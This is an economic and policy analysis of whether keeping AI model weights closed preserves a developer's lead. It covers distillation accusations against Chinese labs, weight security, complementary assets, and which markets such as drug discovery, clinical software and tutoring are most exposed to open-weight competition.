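Such a lead will last longer if regulators let a company switch to a better model after a brief check, because the company can then keep its approval and customers while using the best model available. If it has to repeat the whole approval process, it may be stuck with an old model while newcomers start with a better one. Regulators have good reason to ask for some new testing, since Flathers and colleagues found that newer models sometimes do worse.

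A lead in clinical use will probably last longer than a lead in test scores. Competitors can match test scores in one to six months, while a one-year pilot covers only the simplest kind of prescribing. But a company could build the same clinical lead on a model that anyone can download, provided it keeps its patient data, hospital contracts and approvals. A medical developer therefore has less to lose from publishing weights than one would expect from its test scores, unless it trained the model on valuable private data.

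## Does keeping weights closed preserve the lead?

A developer that publishes its weights gives the capability to anyone who downloads them, starting that day. If it withholds them, everyone else waits until another developer publishes an equivalent model, and that wait is the only part of the developer's lead that comes from withholding.

If a company withholds a model's weights and is still ahead later because it has trained a better model, that lead is not a benefit of withholding them, since the company would have been ahead anyway. The same is true of any customers it would have kept if it had released the weights.

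Published weights also help rivals build their next model. SoupFold, for example, averages the internal tables of four protein models, so its builders needed all four sets of weights. Counting only the wait leaves out this help, which is hard to express in months.

The length of the wait depends on how fast a capability spreads by other routes.

### News, papers and people

Rivals sometimes need little more than the news that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that it can be done. After DeepMind showed what AlphaFold 2 could do, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold was good but clearly less accurate, scoring 80.3% on a standard measure of structural accuracy compared with 90.2%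 for AlphaFold 2.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days later, using about a tenth of the training computation if Epoch's rough guess for o1 is right. Epoch's writer had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks.

A published method saves a rival some experiments, but the rival still has to train the model, which might take three months. Papers also omit details, such as the small technical settings missing from DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 3, but people who change jobs can take such details with them. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that such secrets often fit into a sentence or two (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

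Staff move both to and from the leading labs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so job moves may help the leaders as much as anyone. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu (the Chinese company behind Z.ai) use far more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They probably wouldn't do that if they could learn everything they needed from papers and rivals' former employees.

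### How distillation works

A rival can also learn from the closed model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many requests, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015. For each word, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word *w*, by minimising

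−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "kinase" a probability of 70% and "receptor" 25%. The student learns that both words are plausible and which is likelier.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the teacher produced, *w*\*, so the student minimises −log *q*(*w*\*) instead. The student learns less from each answer and needs more of them. This is one way closed weights do slow copying, since anyone with the weights can compute all the probabilities.

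AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distil other people's models for research. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models, which their terms of service forbid. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mainly by supplying data, but Toner stresses that it cannot reproduce a whole model.

### The accusations of 2026

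Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a developer maintains its lead by releasing new models, each release also gives distillers a new model whose outputs they can train on.

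Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. The observation periods differ, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
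| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the exchanges may not have been used as training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

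On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency CISA accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's Foreign Ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded. Four of the named companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless, but defended distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July, Beijing had countered by accusing US AI firms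 of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

### How much can distillation explain?

The American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most independent analysts think it matters less. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

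Epoch's analysis asks whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. (In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.) Some of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
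| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model was slightly behind on MATH, a set of contest problems, but far behind on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A rival could therefore copy a narrow skill with few resources, but would need more to copy broad scientific ability.

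Epoch AI also looked at the open model Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was only one part of that training, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation might cut the computing needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

The student model also needs training that distillation from a teacher can't replace. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures. A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models, wrote in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the big improvements.

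In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert used the February figures to estimate that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), which he thought was enough to improve a model noticeably. By comparison, one of the fine-tuning sets for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

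DeepSeek's July total was about 80 times larger, so Lambert's conclusion about it may no longer hold. But those exchanges took place after CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, so they can't explain how well that model did.

None of this evidence shows how many months distillation takes off the lag. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the collected data went into which model, or how the same model would have turned out without it. Lambert doubted that the effect on the lag would be easy to measure. ByteDance reportedly banned distillation of rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), so its founder evidently thought that distillation helped. But ByteDance differs from the other companies in too many ways for its progress to show how much distillation helps.

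New safeguards against distillation have just begun to provide a better test. In October, Anthropic said early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If other American companies achieve similar reductions and distillation matters a great deal, the lag should grow in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in early November, probably came out too soon to be affected.

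Distillation requires access to the teacher model, so a developer that wants to prevent it has to restrict access as well as withhold the weights. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. IsoDDE is safer because outsiders cannot send it requests. Closed weights give less protection to a company that sells a scientific model to anyone than to one that uses the model in-house. Leaving sensitive science out of the public version may not be enough to prevent copying, because Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilled reasoning can improve a student model's abilities in biology even when the exchanges contain little biology.

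### Theft of weights and theft of methods

Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model without having to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. It covers 38 methods of attack, according to Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it.

Security level 1 is enough to stop amateurs. Level 3 should stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that a leading state has made a top-priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a detailed standard for level 5, came out only in 2026. Laboratories do not publicly say which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a closed model's lead a capable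 state could eliminate by stealing the weights once.

The thefts Toner described to the Senate were of information other than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes also, so their size alone is not much protection.

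Methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few secure places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. To keep its methods from the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication. These measures would probably slow its research, and a developer whose lead depends on being faster than its rivals could lose more of that lead by slowing down than it saves by keeping its methods secret.

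### What else keeps a developer ahead

Epoch AI considers computing power the most important advantage in general models. A developer with more of it can run more experiments, train larger models and, increasingly, have its own AI systems do research. It keeps this advantage even if it publishes a model's weights, because it can still train the next model first.

Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given how much more computing power their developers had. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he still expected them to do so, partly because developers now learn from how customers use their models at work. Open-weight developers get less of this information, since people can download a model and run it without the developer seeing how they use it.

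The need for computing power does much less to protect a specialised model, since many drug companies could afford to train one like OpenDDE. Private data and know-how matter more. Much of the know-how stays private even if the developer publishes the weights, because the file doesn't record how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. But the file does contain what the model learned from the data. If a company trained a model on 20,000 private protein structures and published the weights, its rivals would get much of the benefit of those structures without seeing them. Closed weights are therefore most useful to a developer whose lead comes from private data.

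### Three degrees of secrecy

If secrecy were the main thing that made leads last, capabilities should spread fastest when developers publish the weights, more slowly when they publish only the method, and slowest when they publish neither. The few dated cases do not follow that order:

| Published | Capability | First open rival | Open model that fully matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | RFdiffusion3 | no wait | no wait |
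| Method only | AlphaFold 3 | about 6 months | 21 months (ligands), 25 months (antibodies) |
| Neither | AlphaFold 2, before its paper | 7 months, less accurate | none before DeepMind published |
| Neither | o1-preview's reasoning | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Neither | Olympiad gold, 2025 | about 4 months | about 4 months |
| Neither | IsoDDE | 143 days, close only on antibodies | none after 9 months (affinity) |

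Publishing a model's weights clearly removes the wait for an open equivalent. Among the closed models that open ones have caught up with, AlphaFold 3 took the longest to match, even though DeepMind described its method at length. The two matched most quickly were language models whose developers published neither weights nor method. Competition and the speed of checking results may matter more than what the developer published. Many well-funded companies build language models, and a computer can check many of the answers used to train them, while protein modelling has fewer competitors and slower checks.

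Comparing AlphaFold 2 with AlphaFold 3 removes some of these differences. Rivals needed seven months to produce a weaker version of AlphaFold 2 from an outline, and six to produce a rough equivalent of AlphaFold 3 from a full description. The full description may have made the copy better without making it much quicker. However, the teams copying AlphaFold 3 could also build on AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had published by then. IsoDDE could end up with the longest lead in the table, or an open model could match it next month.

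Six cases are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from the difficulty of the problem, the number of rivals and their funding. Developers also choose how much to publish, and a company that has found something hard to copy has more to gain by hiding it. Secretive companies would therefore tend to have longer leads even if secrecy did nothing to extend them.

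## Which markets would open-weight competition affect most?

An open-weight rival costs a closed developer money only if customers switch to it. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, switched some of its work to an open-weight model in August 2026. Its gross margin had fallen from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, because its customers were using more AI and Harvey was paying more to rent closed models (Constantin, 2026, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*). The margin became positive again after Harvey released its own model, built on Kimi K3, and made some other changes.

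Hospitals and drug companies have different reasons to switch or stay. Five features of a market matter most:

1. Whether buyers need the best model or one that is good enough. If good enough will do, an open model can win customers without catching the leader.
2. How much price matters, which depends on how large the model's cost is next to everything else the buyer pays for.
3. Whether the data must stay on the buyer's premises. A downloaded model can run there, while most closed models can't.
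4. How much buyers want to adapt the model to their own work.
5. How far complementary assets, the things a company needs besides the invention, decide who wins.

Complementary assets can protect a closed developer or hand its profits to somebody else, depending on who owns them.

### Who profits from an invention

The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner in the United States in 1973. The scanner, which makes cross-sectional pictures of the body, was the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays. EMI lost its market lead within six years, and by the eighth year it had left the business to companies that entered later.

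The economist Teece (1986) tried to explain such failures in *Profiting from technological innovation*. He argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than the inventor. For a machine like the scanner, these assets include manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support.

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, sorts these assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. A factory for running shoes is generic, because it can make a new shoe with mostly the same equipment. An asset is specialised if it depends on the invention or the invention depends on it, but not both. Container shipping needed trucks more than trucks needed containers, since a truck could easily go back to carrying other loads. An asset is cospecialised if it and the invention depend on each other,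 as with Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped to service it.

Generic assets, such as rented computers for running a model, don't protect a company from competition because rivals can get them too. A working link between one company's clinical assistant and a hospital's records is closer to cospecialised, because the assistant is much less useful without the records and the hospital has arranged its routines around the assistant.

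How much these assets matter depends on how easily others can copy the invention. Teece writes that patents protect new chemical products fairly well, but that rivals can cheaply work around many other patents. Secrecy protects an invention only if the company can sell the product without revealing how it works. A closed model sold over the internet partly meets that condition because customers see its answers but not its weights, though they can train other models on those answers.

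Teece also expects competition to change as a product matures. Companies first compete over its design, but once one design becomes standard, price and complementary assets matter more. Something similar should happen in AI when several models can do a job well enough.

### Coding as a comparison

Coding has the best records of what buyers do. Many come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code.

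Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had about 80% of the usage on OpenRouter and 96% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. The revenue figure follows from the other two. If closed models have a share *u* of usage and cost *r* times as much, their share of revenue is

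*ur* ÷ (*ur* + 1 − *u*).

With *u* = 0.8 and *r* = 6, this is 96%.

Usage has since shifted far toward open-weight models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. The investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts open-weight models' share of usage there at 69.1%, leaving out models he could not classify. At that share, if closed models still cost six times as much, their developers would collect about 73% of the revenue even though open-weight models had most of the usage.

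Do buyers need the best model? In coding, they behave as if they do. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the weekly revenue of 358 model versions on OpenRouter. A leading version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of settling in, and newer versions from other companies took four fifths of what it lost. In their model of demand, a version's share falls at the rate

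decay = β × *g*,

where *g* is how fast rivals' models improve and β is how strongly buyers respond to improvement.

The rate of decay varied greatly between uses. In programming, a leading version's share of usage halved in nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share did not fall at all. Translation customers apparently had a model that was good enough and saw no reason to move. (Habit would produce the same pattern, so slow decay does not prove that a cheaper model would win them over.)

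The evidence on price is less clear. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But it compared different models, and the more expensive ones tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. It also found that closed models served the more valuable tasks and open models the low-cost, high-volume ones. Zhang and colleagues found that price competition explained almost none of the share a model version lost. Open-weight models may therefore have grown mainly by taking on new work that would have been too expensive before.

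Open weights lower prices because any company with suitable computers can sell access to the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same ability. The discount is smaller among the best models. In September 2026, the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed model, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek also raised its output prices in August, to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level.

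A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per job if it writes more text. In a test of programming-like tasks reported in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as much text as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when allowed to reason at length. It cost $0.83 per run, compared with $0.61 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It examined three companies closely, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

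| Company | What it uses | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, for customer support | about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and 250,000 summaries of cases and calls |
| Anysphere | a Moonshot model, as the base of Composer 2 | the main in-house model in its coding tool, Cursor |
| DoorDash | Chinese models for various jobs | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run |

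Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid the Chinese developers anything. DoorDash said replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost at once. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve millions of people with it.

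The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes adoption to low cost, customisation and near-best performance, three of the five features in the test. Supply could also change. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep using the models they already have, but those would soon fall behind.

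Fear of losing a supplier is another reason to switch to open weights, which a supplier can't withdraw once the customer has downloaded them. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool, OpenAI moved to end its contract with the company. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, while building its own.

Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were still far from the norm at large companies in August, though they were more popular in highly regulated industries. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% of respondents complained of poor performance from open models, while more cited computing costs, security and maintenance.

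The product around a model can keep customers even when a rival model scores higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on some of its tests but still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Harvey still needs Anthropic's Opus for its hardest tasks, according to a slide that Anthropic showed investors. Anysphere, by contrast, owns its coding tool and can put an open model inside it. As Teece would predict, Anthropic and Anysphere each have a complementary asset in their coding tools.

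### Selling access and selling discoveries

A company that sells access to a scientific model is in much the same position as one that sells access to a coding model. Once an equivalent open model exists, any host can offer it, so the developer of the closed model must charge less or offer something extra. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same open model listed fairly similar prices but differed a lot in speed, reliability and the length of text they accepted. Hosts can still charge for good service, even though none of them has exclusive access to the model.

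Open-weight competition affects a company differently if it sells what its model finds. Once the company has patented a drug molecule, others can use an equivalent open model to search for similar molecules, but they can't sell the patented one. The drug's price depends on the patent, rival treatments and what insurers will pay, and very little on the cost of running the model.

Open weights can still hurt such a company before it files its patent, because they let more competitors search for drugs against the same protein, and a competitor may find one first. A lead of a few months could therefore be worth a great deal for one molecule and nothing for another that no rival was pursuing.

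The same model can support both businesses. According to NTI, Nabla, which designs biological drugs, keeps its latest models in-house, as Isomorphic does. The spread of open models therefore does not force either company to cut access prices.

### Structure-prediction and drug-discovery software

The market for protein structure prediction software is probably the scientific market most exposed to open-weight competition. Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 are free for commercial use, and a chemist can try several such models on the same protein. Companies without a computing team can also use OpenFold3 through a website (Dogum, 2025, *OpenFold3 Released*). For routine predictions, sellers of closed software compete with models that cost users little more than the computing.

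Price matters less in drug development than in customer support. Drug companies spend far more on laboratory work and clinical trials than on structure predictions, so they would pay extra for a model that saved them a few failed experiments. But they don't need the best model for every job. They can tolerate errors in a quick ranking of thousands of molecules, because chemists will test the top candidates anyway. They need more accuracy when choosing which molecule to take into an expensive animal study.

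Open-weight competition therefore matters most for tasks where open models are good enough. They match AlphaFold 3 on many proteins and come fairly close to IsoDDE on antibodies, but trail well behind it on unfamiliar ligands. A closed developer would find few buyers for AlphaFold 3's accuracy on ordinary ligands, but could charge a high price for IsoDDE's reported accuracy on unfamiliar ones, at least until someone publishes an equal model.

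Open developers also need income. Understanding AI reports that Boltz plans to keep its models open and charge for related services, such as fine-tuning on a company's own data, but warns that its incentives could lead it to charge for the models themselves. If Boltz closed its future models, customers could still use Boltz-2 under its permanent free licence, so Boltz would have to offer something clearly better to get them to pay.

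### Drug companies' own models

Drug companies are protective of their data, but they have helped pay for an open model through OpenFold. Its members did not want to depend on Google for a tool they couldn't easily build alone. In return for their support, they get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities.

The arrangement is also cheap. The project had used roughly $17 million of computing by December 2025. Split 37 ways, that is about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI points out is less than the cost of a commercial licence. Various organisations donated the computing, so no member received a bill for exactly that amount. AlQuraishi estimated that the training dataset alone cost around $15 million to make. One large drug company could afford to train a model by itself, but sharing the cost of the data makes more sense.

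Teece's argument explains why the companies can let rivals have the result. They make their money from patented drugs, and they own the laboratories, trial organisations and sales forces needed to develop and sell them. A cheap model makes those assets more productive, whereas a supplier with a monopoly on the best model could demand a share of the profit. Still, their support doesn't mean they favour openness in general. In Understanding AI's view, the companies would take exclusive access if they could get it, and releasing the model to everyone was a compromise with the academics who were building it.

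Drug companies keep what they add to the model private. In the joint training of OpenFold3, the software runs inside each company and sends back only results such as updated weights. Woody Sherman of OpenFold told Dogum that companies were still wary because "data is gold in drug discovery" and a leak could destroy years of work overnight. Open weights suit these companies, which need to keep their data on the premises and want to adapt the model to their own chemistry.

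Some companies have enough computing power to go further alone. Eli Lilly is building a facility with 1,016 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips for its TuneLab programme. In 17 days, those chips could supply all the GPU-hours that Aureka needed for OpenDDE.

Large drug companies may prefer to do this work themselves. *Productivity and the role of complementary assets in firms' demand for technology*, a study of the industry's technology deals by Ceccagnoli, Graham and colleagues, found that companies with more cospecialised assets, or more productive research of their own, were less likely to buy technology from outside. The study is older than these models, though, and small biotech companies may well prefer a ready-made service.

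Drug companies buy closed models too. NTI reports that Amgen and Moderna were among the first partners for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model. A general model that reads papers and runs software is harder to build than a protein model, and the two do different jobs. Open-weight competition is therefore likely to cut spending on protein models from outside suppliers first, while drug companies keep renting general models that remain clearly ahead of open ones.

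### Clinical notes and decision support

Writing up consultations and recommending treatments are different markets for language models, and several features of the first favour open weights. A doctor can read a draft note and correct it, so a hospital may accept a model that is slightly worse and much cheaper. The volume of notes is also high, every note contains private information, and each specialty has its own format.

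Abridge, a leading supplier of software that turns doctors' conversations with patients into notes, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, according to Constantin. That would make Abridge less dependent on closed developers, but hospitals may not pay less. Abridge keeps its customers and its connections to their record systems whichever model it uses, so it could keep any savings.

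A hospital could also download a model and run it on its own machines. Kulp's finding that open models are more popular in regulated industries is consistent with this, but it does not show how many hospitals do so. Privacy concerns can remain even when the data stays in the building. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. Closed suppliers often include compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, in their standard service, while a hospital that runs its own model has to arrange compliance, repairs and updates itself.

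A model's origin may matter more to hospitals than to a food-delivery company. The House investigation recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If such rules applied to hospitals, price pressure would have to come from American open models like Nvidia's, which have generally trailed the Chinese ones.

Decision support is less exposed to open-weight competition. A missed diagnosis can cost far more than the model does, so hospitals have good reason to pay for the safest product. Closed models have scored much better on safety and ethics questions. Regulatory approvals and clinical evidence also protect a product's owner, even if the product runs on an open model.

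### Proofs, software and chips

A computer can check a formal proof that a program or chip does what its designers intended, so the customer doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof. A cheap model can try many times, and the checker will reject its mistakes.

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the average cost of getting a correct proof is

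*c* ÷ *p*.

If a closed model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, each proof costs $12.50 on average. With an open model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, the average is $5, so the weaker model is the better buy if the customer can wait.

Cheap attempts don't help if *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is zero, as it may be for Kimi K3 on research problems like those in First Proof. Attempts also aren't really independent, since a model that lacks the key idea on one attempt will probably lack it on the next. Open weights should therefore put more pressure on prices for routine verification, which involves many small, similar proofs, than on prices for research mathematics.

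Chip designers have other reasons to like open weights. They can run the model on their own machines, which keeps unfinished designs secret, and train it on their own code, which should make it more useful to them than a general model. But they still need engineers who can state exactly what the chip is supposed to do, because a correct proof about the wrong specification is useless. Writing the specification may cost more than generating the proof.

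Few customers pay for individual theorems, so a developer would lose few sales in research mathematics to a cheaper open model. A famous proof brings the developer publicity and may attract staff and investors, but the commercial value is more likely to come from using the same skill in verification, cryptography or engineering.

### Industrial biotechnology and farming

Companies that design enzymes for factories can use many of the same protein models as drug companies. Dogum quotes OpenFold's announcement, which names enzymes, biosensors and biomaterials as uses for OpenFold3. RFdiffusion3 is a free tool for designing proteins. Sellers of closed design software therefore face open competition in this market too.

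The model is only a small part of the work, however. In a project with OpenAI, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to design and run 36,000 experiments in its automated laboratory. NTI cites this as progress but says physical laboratory work is still a major constraint, because automated laboratories can perform particular procedures but can't do everything a researcher does. Companies also need complementary assets that open weights don't provide, such as laboratories, fermentation plants and field trials. Free models would benefit an enzyme maker that has a good plant, but one without a plant would still have to find a partner.

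Price should matter more in these markets than in drugs, because a bulk enzyme usually sells for far less than a new medicine and leaves less money for software. Farmers have an even stronger reason to want cheap models that run locally. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. A closed model that needs an internet connection couldn't do that, however accurate it was. Seed companies are less exposed to open-weight competition, since their profits depend on tested varieties, patents and distribution.

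### Tutoring in science and mathematics

Most pupils need help with material that textbooks have explained for decades, so a tutoring company rarely needs the best mathematical model. DeepSeek V4 Flash did well even on Olympiad problems, which are much harder than school ones, at a tiny fraction of Claude Fable 5's cost. That saving would matter to a service with millions of pupils.

Tutoring takes more than the ability to solve problems. A tutor has to work out why a pupil made a mistake and decide how much to reveal, and a wrong explanation does more harm to a beginner than to a mathematician who can spot the error. The developer of a closed model that taught noticeably better could still charge more for it. A tutoring company could instead fine-tune an open model on its own lessons and its pupils' mistakes, if it had permission to use them.

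Being able to adapt an open model matters most where the market is too small to interest a large developer. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A school system teaching in such a language may have to adapt an open model or go without. Larger school systems have more choice, and the lesson plans, the contract and the teachers' trust may matter more to them than which model a product uses.

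### The markets ranked

The table below ranks markets by how much open-weight competition would reduce the price a developer can charge for a closed model. It includes coding for comparison. The last row covers the price of a drug instead, because the company sells the drug and not the model.

| Rank | Market | Exposure | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | General coding | high, except for the hardest work | buyers can switch easily, but many still pay for the best model | strong: usage, prices and named companies |
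| 1 | Structure-prediction software | high, except for unfamiliar ligands | several good models are free for commercial use | moderate: licences and test scores, but no sales figures |
| 2 | Drug companies' in-house models | high for outside suppliers of protein models | companies want to adapt models and keep their data private | moderate: funding and joint training, with few public results |
| 3 | Industrial and agricultural biotechnology | fairly high for design software | free protein tools, and farmers who need models to work offline | weak: a few examples |
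| 4 | Science and mathematics tutoring | fairly high | cheap models already solve much harder problems than pupils face | weak: solving costs, not sales or learning results |
| 5 | Clinical notes | medium | doctors can correct drafts, but hospitals also buy integration and compliance | weak: one supplier's plans and general surveys |
| 6 | Routine software and chip verification | medium | a checker rejects bad proofs, so cheap models can keep trying | weak: reasoning from costs, not adoption |
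| 7 | Clinical decision support | low for now | safety, approval and liability matter more than price | moderate on test scores, weak on purchases |
| 8 | Research mathematics | low for now | open models trail badly, and few customers pay for theorems | moderate on ability, weak on demand |
| 9 | Patented drugs found with a model | very low once patented | the patent excludes rivals, whichever model they use | moderate: Teece's account of chemical patents, but no sales data for AI-designed drugs |

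## Does a lead of a few months pay for closed weights, for a company or a country?

A company that withholds its weights earns extra profit while nobody else has an equivalent model. But published weights can attract users who build on the model, outsiders who improve it, customers who pay for hosting, and researchers who want their work to be public. The company can still publish later, but by then another open model may have taken most of those users.

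### The break-even calculation

Suppose a company earns *m* dollars a month more with closed weights than with published ones, for an exclusivity period of *T* months. It discounts later profits at a monthly rate *r*, because money that arrives later is worth less to it. Let *B* be the present value of what publishing now would bring, beyond what publishing at the end of the period would bring. Withholding pays if

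*m* ÷ (1 + *r*) + *m* ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + *m* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ > *B*,

which simplifies to

*m* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ) ÷ *r* > *B*.

The table works this out for three invented companies. For each of them, *r* is 1% and openness is worth $80 million.

| Extra profit per month | Total over 3 months | Over 6 months | Over 18 months | Break-even period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $6 million | $12 million | $33 million | 51 months |
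| $10 million | $29 million | $58 million | $164 million | 8.4 months |
| $20 million | $59 million | $116 million | $328 million | 4.1 months |

The company that gains $10 million a month should publish its weights if it expects three or six months of exclusivity and withhold them if it expects 18. Withholding the weights of a general language model would not pay in any of the three cases, because the average lag is only about four months. AlphaFold 3's lead on ligands lasted about 21 months, and withholding weights for a lead that long would pay in two of the cases.

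Real companies can't estimate these numbers so precisely. Outside improvements accumulate, so 18 months of secrecy probably costs more than three months. But *B* would have to more than double before the $10 million company did better by publishing at 18 months. *T* can also be shorter than the open-weight lag, because a closed competitor can end most of the extra profit early.

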